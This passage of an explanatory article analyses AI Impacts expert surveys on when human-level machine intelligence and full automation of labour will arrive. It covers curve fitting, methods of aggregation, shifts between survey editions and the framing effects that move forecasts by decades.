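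Curves also make the editions easier to compare. "Within 10 years" meant by 2032 in the 2022 survey and by 2033 in the 2023 survey, but a curve gives a probability for any year.

### Fitting a curve to each respondent

AI Impacts uses gamma curves, a family that statisticians often use for waiting times. Two numbers determine each curve, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability that the milestone arrives within t years is

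F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve approach 100% in the long run. Raising θ stretches the curve over a longer period. If k is 1 or less, the chance of arrival is highest at the very start and shrinks from then on. If k is greater than 1, the chance rises to a peak and then declines.

A computer then looks for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the respondent's three points. If she gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, it minimises

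(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

This is the method of least squares. It works for both question formats, because each produces three pairs of a time and a probability.

The respondent imagined earlier gave 5, 20 and 60 years for 10%, 50% and 90%. Her fitted curve would be at about 11%, 49% and 91% at those times, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers and so can match two points exactly, but usually not three.

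### Averaging the curves

For each year, the team takes the mean of all the respondents' probabilities. With N respondents, the aggregate forecast is

A(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

and the 50% date is the time at which A(t) = 0.5. Both question formats go into the same average. The result is what someone would believe if she thought that one of the respondents had the right curve, but had no idea which one.

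When k is 1, the gamma formula simplifies to F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the number of years until the 50% date. The chance that the milestone still hasn't arrived halves every m years. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all have curves of this kind, with 50% dates 5, 20 and 100 years ahead.

After 18 years, Ana's curve is at 92%, Ben's at 46% and Chloe's at 12%. The average is 50%, so the aggregate 50% date is about 18 years ahead. That is close to the median of their three individual 50% dates (20 years) and far from the mean (about 42 years).

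The average curve takes about 175 years to reach 90%. Ana's curve reaches 90% after 17 years and Ben's after 66. By year 175, both are above 99% but Chloe's is only at 70%, so the wait is almost entirely due to her forecast.

If Chloe's 50% date were 1,000 years ahead instead of 100, the aggregate 50% date would move only from 18 to 22 years, but the 90% date would move from 175 to about 1,740. However late her date is, it can't lower the average probability for any year by more than about 33 percentage points. A late enough date can therefore delay the aggregate 90% date without limit, but not the 50% date.

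The early end of an aggregate curve also depends on a minority. In the example, the average reaches 10% in less than two years, and three-quarters of that 10% comes from Ana. Something similar happened in the 2023 survey, where the aggregate gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, four years ahead, which is earlier than the typical answer in either question format. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the raw answers, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities format put the 10% date 5 years ahead, and in the fixed-years format the median probability of HLMI within 10 years was 10%.

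### What a gamma curve can't represent

Every gamma curve starts at 0% and eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that there is a 20% chance HLMI will never arrive. A curve for that view would have to level off at 80%.

Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with 100,000,000 years in the 2023 data, and with the largest number any other respondent had given in the 2022 data. The exact number made no difference to the results, but the curve still loses part of what the respondent meant. If a respondent answers 20 years for 10%, 50 years for 50% and "never" for 90%, the closest gamma curve passes through her first two points and reaches 90% after about 100 years, although she said the probability would never get that high.

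Few people seem to have answered this way about HLMI. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answer for the 90% date was 50 years, while the mean was about 457,000 years. Four answers of "never" among the 875 respondents would be enough to produce that mean. Müller and Bostrom got more "never" answers for the 90% date, but their respondents could tick a box for "never". AI Impacts gives respondents a blank field for a number, so some who meant "never" may have typed a large number instead.

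A gamma curve also has at most one peak, so it can't capture the view that HLMI will come either soon or late, but probably not in between. A researcher might hold this view because she thinks current methods will either succeed within ten years or fail completely, in which case the field would need most of a century to find new ones. Her fitted curve will give the middle decades more probability than she does. The average of many gamma curves can have several peaks, so this limit applies only to individual curves.

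Adamczewski found that the typical fit in the 2023 data was acceptable, but that more than 15% were extremely poor. This was partly because least squares treats a miss of 5 percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%, although moving from 99% to 94% makes the milestone six times as likely to be missed. As a result, the fitted curve sometimes matched two points exactly and missed the third. One respondent had given a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

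His alternative is to minimise the log loss,

−Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))]

which heavily penalises a curve that is nearly certain when the respondent is not. He also tried other families of curves, including a flexible type of his own that passes through all three points exactly. His open code, which he published as *espai* under the name tadamcz, lets anyone change the type of curve, the measure of fit and the method of combining curves.

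None of these changes to the fitting made much difference to the aggregate. Adamczewski writes that he doesn't fully understand why. Part of the explanation is probably that the aggregate is an average of probabilities. Changing one person's 90% to 99.98% seriously distorts her view, but it adds only 10 percentage points to one of the roughly 1,700 numbers being averaged.

The raw answers about HLMI can be used to check the gamma method without fitting any curves. In the fixed-years format, respondents gave an average probability of 34.7% for 20 years ahead and 54.6% for 40 years ahead. A straight line between those averages crosses 50% after about 35 years, and the gamma method gives 34 years for the same respondents.

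The choice of curve is harder to check for FAOL. The last date in the fixed-years format was 50 years ahead, in 2073, and at least half of the respondents gave FAOL a probability of 10% or less by then. Their answers contain very little information about when they would reach 50%, so that date depends largely on the shape of the fitted curve. The published 50% date for FAOL, 2116, was 93 years ahead. Other smooth curves give similar results, but they also extrapolate these respondents' views beyond 2073.

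### Other ways to combine forecasts

The simplest alternative is to take the median of everyone's 50% dates, as Müller and Bostrom did, which limits the influence of extreme answers. The mean of their dates was 2081, 41 years later than the median. The gap was much greater in the AI Impacts data, where the median 50% date for HLMI in the fixed-probabilities format was 20 years away and the mean was 1,310 years away.

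An analyst can also take the median probability for each year and draw a curve through the results. This produces the same curve as taking the median date for each probability. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but hadn't seen a proof. For an odd number of respondents, the proof is short. A respondent's curve is at 50% or higher in 2050 exactly when her 50% date is 2050 or earlier, so the same people meet both conditions. The same is true for any other year and probability. With an even number, the analyst averages the two middle answers, which can make the two curves differ slightly.

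A third method takes the geometric mean of people's odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The analyst multiplies all N people's odds together, takes the Nth root and converts the result back into a probability.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives more weight to extreme forecasts than averaging the probabilities does. Adamczewski gives the example of two people who assign probabilities of 1% and 10%. Their average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2%. If the first person's forecast is ten times lower, at 0.1%, the average barely changes, to 5.05%, but the probability from the geometric mean falls to 1.0%.

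Here are the results of each method for Ana, Ben and Chloe, in years:

| Method | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | 50% date if Chloe's is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the curves | 1.8 | 18 | 175 | 22 |
| Median of the curves or dates | 3.0 | 20 | 66 | 20 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.1 | 17 | 45 | 26 |
| Mean of the dates | 6.3 | 42 | 138 | 342 |

The median curve is Ben's curve, since he is always in the middle. It covers a much shorter period than the average because it doesn't depend on how far Ana and Chloe are from him. With the geometric mean of odds, the person closest to certainty has the most influence. Ana is 99.8% sure that the milestone will have arrived within 45 years, and this outweighs Chloe's 27%, so the combined forecast for that point is 90%.

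The geometric mean of odds doesn't work for the 2023 survey because many respondents gave answers of 0% or 100%, and many of the fitted curves are practically at one or the other. A single 0% makes the combined probability 0%, whatever the other answers are. If someone else answers 100% for the same year, the result is undefined.

Atkinson, a co-author of a review of AI timelines by the research organisation Epoch, also fitted gamma curves to another set of AGI forecasts and combined them this way. He got a 50% chance of AGI by 2043 and described the results as similar to the original aggregate.

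For the survey data, Adamczewski tried capping extreme forecasts so that the calculation would work. The results depended heavily on where he put the cap, so he didn't use them for his main estimate. He also noticed that the plain average roughly matches the geometric mean of odds when probabilities below about 10% are counted as 10% and those above about 90% as 90%. He considers that cap drastic, since the survey itself asks for 10% and 90% dates. Whether such a cap is a mistake depends on how much the people who answer 0% or 100% really know. Many of them are probably overconfident, in which case it helps to give their exact numbers little weight.

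### What the confidence band measures

The AI Impacts charts show the aggregate curve with a narrow band around it, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The band shows how precisely the survey has estimated the average opinion. It is not a range of dates in which HLMI will almost certainly arrive.

Grace and colleagues calculated the band for the 2016 survey by bootstrapping. A computer drew a new group of the same size at random from the respondents, so some people appeared more than once and others not at all. It then calculated the aggregate curve for this group. It repeated this process 10,000 times, and the band for each year covers the middle 95% of the results.

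A larger survey therefore has a narrower band, even if its respondents disagree just as much. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many HLMI forecasts as the 2022 survey (1,714 against 461), which should make its band about half as wide. With 1,714 respondents, the band can extend at most about 2.4 percentage points above or below the curve, and only if half of them answered 0% and the other half 100%. Surveying a million researchers would make the band almost disappear without reducing the uncertainty about when HLMI will arrive.

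The band also leaves out errors that affect the whole survey, such as a misleading question or a difference in views between people who answered and people who didn't.

To show how much respondents disagree, Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers and replaced the band with a shaded area containing the middle half of the individual curves. For 2048, the area runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance, and for 2103, from 25% to 100%. He chose the middle half because an area containing 95% of the curves would cover almost the whole chart.

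AI Impacts also publishes charts with a horizontal bar for each milestone, running from the year when the aggregate forecast reaches 25% to the year when it reaches 75%. Unlike the band, these bars represent the respondents' collective uncertainty about the date.

### The 2024 reanalysis

Adamczewski's work on the 2023 data came out in December 2024, and the organisation announced it in AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Besides testing the curve fitting, he proposed a new main estimate that combines HLMI and FAOL. These are the dates at which the curves reach three levels of probability:

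| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, new method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's 50% date for FAOL under the original method is six years earlier than the published 2116. Small differences like this are common when analysts rewrite their code. Grace and colleagues report that the 50% date for HLMI in the 2022 survey moved from 2059 to 2060 after minor changes to the code and the data cleaning. Adamczewski's code also made the analysis easier to repeat, because the original required someone to run a set of files by hand in an undocumented order.

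An online post about the reanalysis is titled *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. The pooled 50% date is 26 years later than the familiar 2047, almost entirely because it includes the FAOL answers. Adamczewski did not find an error in the HLMI forecast. When he analysed the two questions separately with his own method, the 50% dates were very similar to the original ones.

He has good reason to include them, because the two questions describe nearly the same achievement and readers who see two dates tend to repeat only one. He looked at 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

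But pooling requires deciding how much each question should count. Adamczewski weighted the two equally, although 69% of the forecasts were for HLMI. If he had given every forecast the same weight, the pooled date would have been earlier. No weighting is obviously correct, and if respondents thought the two questions were about different things, the pooled date doesn't answer either of them.

Adamczewski also switched from the average to the median, which affects the early and late dates most. For both HLMI and FAOL, the median curve starts below the average curve and later rises above it, as Ben's does in the example. This is why the pooled forecast reaches 80% by 2103, while the original FAOL forecast takes until 2843. He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement and calls the average a reasonable option.

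For FAOL, neither method represents respondents' views well. When Adamczewski plotted the individual probabilities for 2080 and 2100, he found one large group close to 0% and another close to 100%. An average near 50% in those years mostly reflects the similar size of the two groups, since few respondents thought the chances were even. The HLMI answers also vary widely, but they don't split into two groups.

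He recommends that summaries of the survey give two dates instead of one, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Those dates are 55 years apart, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone under the original method. The range is shorter, even though it covers two questions with very different answers, because a median curve leaves out much of the disagreement between respondents. Summaries should therefore show the shaded area beside the two dates.

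## What dates have the AI Impacts surveys given, and how have they moved?

The 50% date for HLMI (machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers) has moved earlier with each edition of the AI Impacts survey. Almost all the movement came after 2022. The dates for 2016 to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 from Portfolio.

| Edition | HLMI, 10% date | HLMI, 50% date | Years ahead | FAOL, 50% date | Years ahead |
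|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | – | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

Portfolio gives the 2022 survey's date as 2059, which was AI Impacts' figure before the revision to 2060. Grace and colleagues also seem to use the older figure in one passage, where they put the 2022 forecast 37 years ahead.

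Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, so the wait shortened by seven years. That doesn't fit the old pattern in which human-level AI always stays about 25 years away. The date then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and another five years earlier in the fourteen months after that. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the first of those periods, and public letters about the dangers of AI followed. These events may have changed researchers' minds, but the dates alone aren't enough to confirm it.

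The FAOL date (all occupations automatable) moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier, then another 18 years earlier. These swings may reflect quite small changes in respondents' answers, because the FAOL date depends on extending many of their curves far beyond those answers. For example, on a gamma curve with k equal to 1, a respondent who gives FAOL a 20% chance within 50 years has a 50% date 155 years ahead. Raising the 20% to 25% moves that date 35 years closer, to 120 years ahead. The same five-point increase in an HLMI forecast, from 50% to 55% within 40 years, would move the 50% date by only about five years. The 10% date for FAOL, which was 2037 in the 2023 survey, is closer to what respondents wrote.

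### Did opinions change, or did the samples?

Grace and colleagues tested whether the fall between 2022 and 2023 could be due to chance. They used Yuen's test, which reduces the influence of extreme answers by dropping a share of the highest and lowest in each group before comparing the averages. They applied it only to the fixed-probabilities answers.

For HLMI, the result was p = .0001. If opinion in the field had stayed the same, two random samples would differ this much about once in 10,000 tries. For FAOL, the result was p = .0052, or about once in 200. The team compared waiting times, not dates, so the year that passed between the surveys accounts for roughly one year of the fall, which is a small part of it. They report no such test for the fixed-years answers, which tend to be later. Even so, in 2023 those answers put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the 2022 forecast for both formats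 combined.

Portfolio doesn't mention a test for the further five-year fall in 2024, but a rough one is possible. If the same share of respondents got the HLMI question as in 2023, about 980 people answered it. With the usual 95% margin, chance could then make the two surveys' average probabilities differ by up to about 4 percentage points. The HLMI curve rises by around one point per year near its middle, so chance could explain a shift of up to about four years. The 2024 shift is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the previous one.

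A significance test only rules out luck in drawing the sample, so the second survey may still have reached a different kind of researcher, although respondents from the venues added in 2023 held similar views to the rest. In 2024 the venues stayed the same, but the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

Surveying the same people again would be a more direct way to find out. AI Impacts hasn't done this, but another team did once, in the long gap between the first two editions.

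### Asking the 2016 respondents again

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey run mainly in September and October 2019. The team contacted all 2,652 authors who had published at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences that AI Impacts had used, and 524 (20%) responded. A technical error had removed some questions from part of the survey, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. The forecasting analysis covers only 296 people, mostly because 214 others skipped the forecasting questions.

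In the 2019 survey, the 289 researchers who gave usable answers on human-level machine intelligence put the 50% date at 2060. The 2016 respondents had said 2061, or 2058 when Zhang and colleagues reanalysed their answers. The reanalysis used a single gamma curve with the median k and median θ of the respondents' fitted curves, instead of averaging those curves. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the 2016 and 2019 curves, and concluded that opinion had been stable.

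But the two groups forecast different milestones. In 2019, the newly contacted researchers estimated when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is an easier milestone than HLMI. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, raising the share of human tasks from 90% to 99% doubled the median wait. If the 2019 respondents were equally sensitive to the definition, their 2060 date for the easier milestone means they expected slower progress than the 2016 group did. They may instead have hardly noticed the definition, in which case opinion may not have changed, and we can't tell which from the main sample.

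The second part of the survey avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues asked all 352 of the 2016 respondents about HLMI, using the original definition. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them with their earlier answers to the same version of the question. In 2016, these 49 people as a group put the 50% date at 2062. Three years later they put it at 2076, so the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57.

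The team found that this 14-year shift was not statistically significant, but the 49 may still have changed their minds. In a sample of 49, the average probability for any given year has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points in either direction. Because the average probability rises by around one point per year, the date could be off by up to 14 years. Asking the same people twice makes a change easier to detect, because someone who was a pessimist in 2016 is probably still one in 2019, and her pessimism cancels out when her two answers are compared. How much easier depends on how steady people's answers are. In this case, it wasn't enough to distinguish a 14-year shift from chance, so the panel would probably also have missed a change as large as the 13-year fall of 2023.

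The 49 who replied to the new survey may not have been typical of the 2016 respondents either. Of them, 14% had an undergraduate degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. Researchers educated in Asia expect HLMI sooner, as they did in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys.

This regional difference provides another check on the fall in 2023, because a sample with more Asian-educated researchers would give an earlier date even if nobody changed their mind. In the 2019 data, researchers with Asian degrees expected a wait 49% shorter than those with North American degrees did. Between 2022 and 2023, the wait for HLMI fell by 37%. To produce that fall, roughly two-thirds of all respondents would have had to be swapped from the North American group to the Asian one, and nothing suggests a change on that scale. Together with the check on venues, this makes a real change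 of opinion by far the most likely explanation for most of the 13-year fall.

### The individual tasks moved much less

Forecasts for individual tasks moved only slightly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones, and the average shift was 1.0 year earlier. If researchers had decided in 2023 that AI was progressing much faster than they had thought, these dates should have moved more.

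In 2023, respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks, including folding laundry, at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. They expected AI to be able to build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model by 2028. Some of the most distant forecasts were in mathematics. VentureBeat lists 22 years for proving theorems publishable in a top journal and 27 years for solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

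Comparing HLMI's 13-year shift with the tasks' average shift of one year is a little unfair, because a task that was only eight years away in 2022 couldn't have moved 13 years earlier. It makes more sense to compare proportions. If the wait for that task had shrunk by 37%, as the wait for HLMI did, it would have been five years away in 2023, and its date would have moved from 2030 to 2028. That is a shift of two years, compared with the actual average of one, so the mismatch is closer to a factor of two than a factor of thirteen. Comparing proportions still doesn't explain why the dates for 11 tasks moved later while HLMI's moved earlier.

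Milestones that had been further away moved more. According to AI Impacts, the forecast date for fully automating the job of AI researcher moved 25 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The wait for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller fell by more than half, which put the date around 2030. The 10% date for HLMI is also consistent with this pattern. It went from seven years away to four, a 43% cut, close to the cut in the 50% date.

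The forecast date for HLMI was 14 years earlier in 2023 than in 2016, but Grace and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 tasks they compared had later dates. The dates for truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson were also later.

Part of this may be because respondents say how many years from now AI will be able to do a task, so they can't name a date in the past. If the 2016 group expected AI to do a task by 2020, the 2023 group had to give a later date, even if they thought AI could already do it. But this can only explain later dates for tasks that the 2016 group expected before 2023.

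Zhang and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in 2019. Their respondents expected several tasks much sooner than the 2016 group had, while the date for human-level machine intelligence hardly moved. The 50% date for an AI-written bestseller, for example, moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034. They suggest that recent advances in language models may explain this change.

So researchers probably don't work out the HLMI date by listing what machines still can't do and estimating when the last item will fall. The questionnaire doesn't require this, and each person sees only four of the 39 tasks. If they did reason this way, HLMI should come after every task that human workers can do. In the 2023 survey, the forecast for HLMI was 24 years away, only two years after publishable theorems and three years before the Millennium Prize problems. People have solved only one of those seven problems,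 so a machine could perhaps outperform human workers without solving any more. But the two years after publishable theorems leave very little time for whichever of the workers' tasks turns out to be hardest.

A simpler explanation is that researchers have a general sense of how fast the field is moving, and shorten or lengthen their timelines as a whole when that sense changes. This would explain why the expected waits for a 10% and a 50% chance of HLMI shrank by similar proportions in 2023.

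A more flattering explanation is that the HLMI date depends on the hardest tasks, not the typical one. A researcher who had expected open-ended reasoning to take until 2060 might have tried ChatGPT and moved that forecast earlier, while leaving her forecast for laundry folding unchanged. The large shift in forecasts for AI researchers' own jobs fits this explanation. Both kinds of thinking probably influenced the answers. Either way, the 13-year fall in the HLMI date doesn't mean that researchers saw 13 years of unexpected progress on tasks they could name.

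### A third estimate, from past progress

AI Impacts also has a way to estimate a date without asking for one. Respondents name the area of AI that they have worked in longest. They then estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered since they started. If someone has worked in an area for T years and says it has covered a fraction f of the distance, then at the same speed the rest will take

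T × (1 − f) / f

more years. Suppose she has worked on machine translation for 10 years and thinks that the field has come 40% of the way in that time. That is 4% a year, so the remaining 60% will take another 15 years.

In 2023, the median of these projections was 19 years, or 2042. Grace and colleagues say that this is not vastly different from the direct forecast of 24 years for HLMI, and it does not support the FAOL date.

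The calculation assumes a constant rate of progress, but in 2023, 60% of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half (compared with 67% and 10% in 2016, and 56% and 18% in 2022). If progress keeps accelerating, the 19-year estimate is too long.

On the other hand, five years is a surprisingly short gap between the two estimates, because reaching human level in one area of AI research is a much smaller achievement than HLMI. The median is an estimate for a typical area, but HLMI also requires the slowest area to reach human level, along with kinds of work that no respondent studies. It also requires machines to be better and cheaper than people, not just as good.

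The projection isn't independent evidence either. Nobody can measure how far machine translation or computer vision is from human level, so the fraction of the distance covered is another guess by the same people. A researcher who feels AGI is close will probably also say her own area is most of the way there.

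## Why does the wording of a question move the answer by decades?

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within either 17 or 34 years, depending on which of two question formats they were given. This is a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by asking the same thing in different ways. The 17-year difference is almost as large as the 19-year shift in the published HLMI date between the 2016 and 2024 surveys.

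### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts analysed HLMI answers from 875 people in the fixed-probabilities format, who named years, and 837 in the fixed-years format, who named probabilities. Grace and colleagues report a 50% date of 2040 for the fixed-probabilities group and 2057 for the fixed-years group.

AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so the gap between the groups comes from either the format or chance. The average probability of arrival within 17 years is about 30% in the fixed-years group and 50% in the other. With groups of this size, chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap of more than 5 points. The fixed-years format also led to later dates in 2016 and 2022.

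Curve fitting doesn't explain the gap either, because the raw answers differ in the same way. In Adamczewski's tabulation, the median respondent who named years gave 20 years as the time until a 50% chance. Among those who named probabilities, the median was 30% for 20 years ahead and reached 50% only for 40 years ahead.

The effect also appears for milestones expected much sooner than HLMI. About 85% of the people who named years expected at least an even chance of automating the job of retail salesperson within 20 years, compared with only about half of those who named probabilities.

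Anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little, is an obvious possible explanation. For example, a respondent who thinks HLMI is 12 years away might see 10, 20 and 40 years on the screen, take them as a hint about the sensible range, and give a later forecast.

If anchoring were the whole explanation, the effect should reverse for a milestone that people expect after the years on offer, such as FAOL. The median respondent who named years gave FAOL a 10% chance within 40 years and a 50% chance within 70, which implies a chance of around 20% within 50 years. The fixed-years format offered 10, 20 and 50 years, so anchoring should have pulled forecasts earlier and raised the 50-year chance above 20%. Instead, the median answer was 10%. Anchoring may still play a part, because the formats' results differ proportionally less for FAOL (a 10% chance within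 40 or 50 years) than for HLMI (within 5 or 10 years). But something else must be making the fixed-years dates later for both.

The probabilities offered in the question may affect answers more than the years do. Asking for a 90% date assumes that the milestone will become 90% likely at some point, and a respondent who doubts this has to type "never" or an enormous number. In the fixed-years format, she can enter 0%. At least half of the respondents did this for FAOL within ten years, and at least 15% did it for HLMI. The fixed-probabilities format may therefore bring dates forward by removing the easiest way to express doubt. This is a conjecture, but it would explain the direction of the effect for both milestones.

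AI Impacts could test both ideas by varying the numbers it supplies. Half of the fixed-years group could see 5, 10 and 20 years instead of the usual set, and half of the fixed-probabilities group could see 1%, 10% and 50%. If changing the years moved the HLMI date, respondents would be anchoring on the years, and if changing the probabilities moved it, the probabilities would be shaping their answers.

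Neither result would show which format produces better forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues made this point about the 2016 survey and noted that its authors hadn't tested the difference statistically. The larger 2023 sample addresses the statistical complaint, but not the question of which format forecasts better.

### What 2047 is an average of

AI Impacts averages the curves of both groups, and this is how 17 and 34 years become the published 24. Splitting the sample in half is a reasonable hedge when nobody knows which format is better, but the published date depends on it. If three-quarters of respondents had received the fixed-probabilities format, the 50% date would have been around 2043. If three-quarters had received the fixed-years format, it would have been around 2052. (These are rough figures, from interpolating between the averages for the two groups.)

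The split matters less when comparing AI Impacts surveys with each other, because it stays the same, but it matters a lot when comparing them with other surveys. Müller and Bostrom supplied the probabilities and asked everyone for years, so their combined date of 2040 should be compared with the date from the fixed-probabilities half of the 2023 survey, which is also 2040. With the format held constant, the date is the same, even though the 2023 survey's milestone is much stricter. Readers who compare 2040 with 2047 instead may mistakenly conclude that experts became more cautious over the decade.

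### Every task or every job

The gap between HLMI (every task) and FAOL (every occupation) is larger still. The 50% date for FAOL was 75 years later than for HLMI in 2016, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. The gap fell to 56 years in the 2024 survey, and according to Portfolio, the researchers still don't know why it is so large.

Curve fitting explains only part of this. Among respondents who named years in 2023, the median date for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years ahead, already 50 years later than for HLMI.

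It is hard to see how HLMI could arrive without FAOL. A nurse, for example, gives injections, writes notes, reassures frightened patients and decides which of these to do first. Each of these is a task, including deciding the order. Once machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, nothing in her job still needs a human, apart from the intrinsic advantages of being human, which both definitions exclude. Cost might justify a gap of a few years between the two, since a nurse can keep an eye on one patient while writing notes about another, and a hospital might need two machines for that.

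If achieving HLMI also means achieving FAOL, then FAOL must be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date. Yet in the fixed-years format, respondents gave an average probability of 35% for HLMI within 20 years and only 12% for FAOL.

Grace and colleagues point to two other differences between the questions. The first is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". People forecasting FAOL had to allow for wars and other catastrophes, which should make their dates later.

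By a rough calculation, this assumption can account for only a small part of the gap. Suppose HLMI and FAOL would arrive together, and the FAOL group gave lower answers only because they allowed for a disruption that stops progress. To lower the 20-year average from 35% to 12%, they would have to see about a 65% chance of such a disruption within 20 years. The ten-year averages, 18% and 6%, imply about the same chance within ten years. Very few people think such a disruption is that likely.

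The second difference is that the FAOL group had just made forecasts for single occupations, ending with one they expected to be among the last to become automatable. This brings to mind the jobs that are hardest to automate. The date a respondent gives for that final occupation also sets a minimum for her FAOL date, since all jobs can't be automatable before that one is.

Respondents do seem to build on that answer. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait for the last occupation fell by about 32 years among people who named years (after removing extreme answers). The wait for FAOL fell by about 38 years and the wait for HLMI by only 12. The margins of error on the first two figures are very wide, so this is only suggestive. Respondents most often chose a last occupation in the "computer and mathematical" category, which got 91 answers, compared with 77 for science and 56 for healthcare.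 AI researchers apparently expect work like their own to be automated last. They know better than most people how hard that work is, but they may also overestimate its difficulty.

But naming a last occupation can't be the whole explanation, because the inconsistency appears before respondents are asked to name one. In 2023, the forecast dates for surgeons and for AI researchers were both later than the date for HLMI. HLMI covers every task that makes up a job, so no single job should come after it. Considering even one whole job seems to lead respondents to give later dates.

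The word "surgeon" brings to mind hospitals, licences and lawsuits, so respondents may consider these as well as AI's ability, even when told to judge feasibility instead of adoption. Sarma and colleagues confused feasibility with adoption when they described FAOL, and a researcher hurrying through a questionnaire could easily do the same.

Alternatively, respondents may have read "every task" loosely, as "nearly every task", which would make their answers much more logical. Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish tasks from jobs by pointing out that AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. Similarly, machines could do 95% of all the tasks in the economy without fully automating a single occupation, if every occupation included something from the remaining 5%. The two milestones coincide only if "every task" is read literally, so someone who takes HLMI to mean 95%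 of tasks can consistently expect FAOL decades later.

A larger experiment could separate most of these explanations. AI Impacts could randomly vary three things: whether the question is about tasks or occupations, whether the questions about individual jobs come first, and whether respondents are told to assume there is no major disruption. With as many respondents as in 2023, each of the eight resulting groups would have about 350 people, enough to detect the causes of a gap of more than 20 percentage points.

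If FAOL forecasts stayed late when respondents skipped the earlier job questions and were given the same assumption as for HLMI, the word "occupations" would be the cause. The earlier questions would be the cause if HLMI forecasts moved decades later among people who had just been asked about surgeons. A ninth group could answer both questions on one page, to show which date people change when they notice the conflict.

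### How much of human work?

By contrast, everyone in the 2018 conference survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues forecast several milestones, each defined as a share of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The table shows the median forecasts in years from 2018, and the last column shows how many of the 164 people gave answers that implied "never".

| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | "Never" |
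|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, collectively | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 5 |
| 90% of tasks, collectively | 10 | 25 | 50 | 6 |
| 90% of tasks, one broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | 8 |
| 99% of tasks, collectively | 25 | 50 | 99 | 15 |
| 99% of tasks, one broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 | 15 |

With each harder milestone, the median date gets later or stays the same, as logic requires. The share of respondents who don't believe the milestone will ever be reached also rises, from 3% for the easiest to 9% for the hardest. These differences are justified, unlike a framing effect, because the milestones themselves are different.

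The survey didn't randomly assign respondents to milestones, though, and its layout made it easy to give consistent answers. The questions ran from 50% to 99% over three pages. Someone who had just written 10 years for half of all tasks and 25 years for 90% of them would naturally write a larger number for 99%. They might have given a quite different number if they had seen only the 99% question.

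Researchers seem to respond to the strictness of a definition mainly when they can see a stricter or looser one next to it. Respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey, who had no easier version of HLMI to compare it with, put the 50% date 45 years ahead. The conference attendees surveyed in 2018 put the 99% milestone 50 years ahead, even though it is easier than HLMI. It leaves out 1% of tasks and requires only the ability of a typical human, with no condition about cost. The two samples differ, but the 2018 one included people from an AGI conference, who tend to give earlier dates.

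Supplying the years doesn't always lead to later forecasts. In the 2018 survey, before the questions in the table, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked what share of human tasks AI could do at three fixed times. The median answers were 21.5% at the time of the survey, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. On a straight line between the last two figures, AI would reach 50% of tasks after seven and a half years. When the same people then gave dates for that milestone, the median 50% date was ten years away. The answers for fixed years implied the earlier date, the opposite of the pattern in the AI Impacts surveys, perhaps because respondents were estimating a share of tasks rather than a probability.

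### Offering "already exists" as an answer

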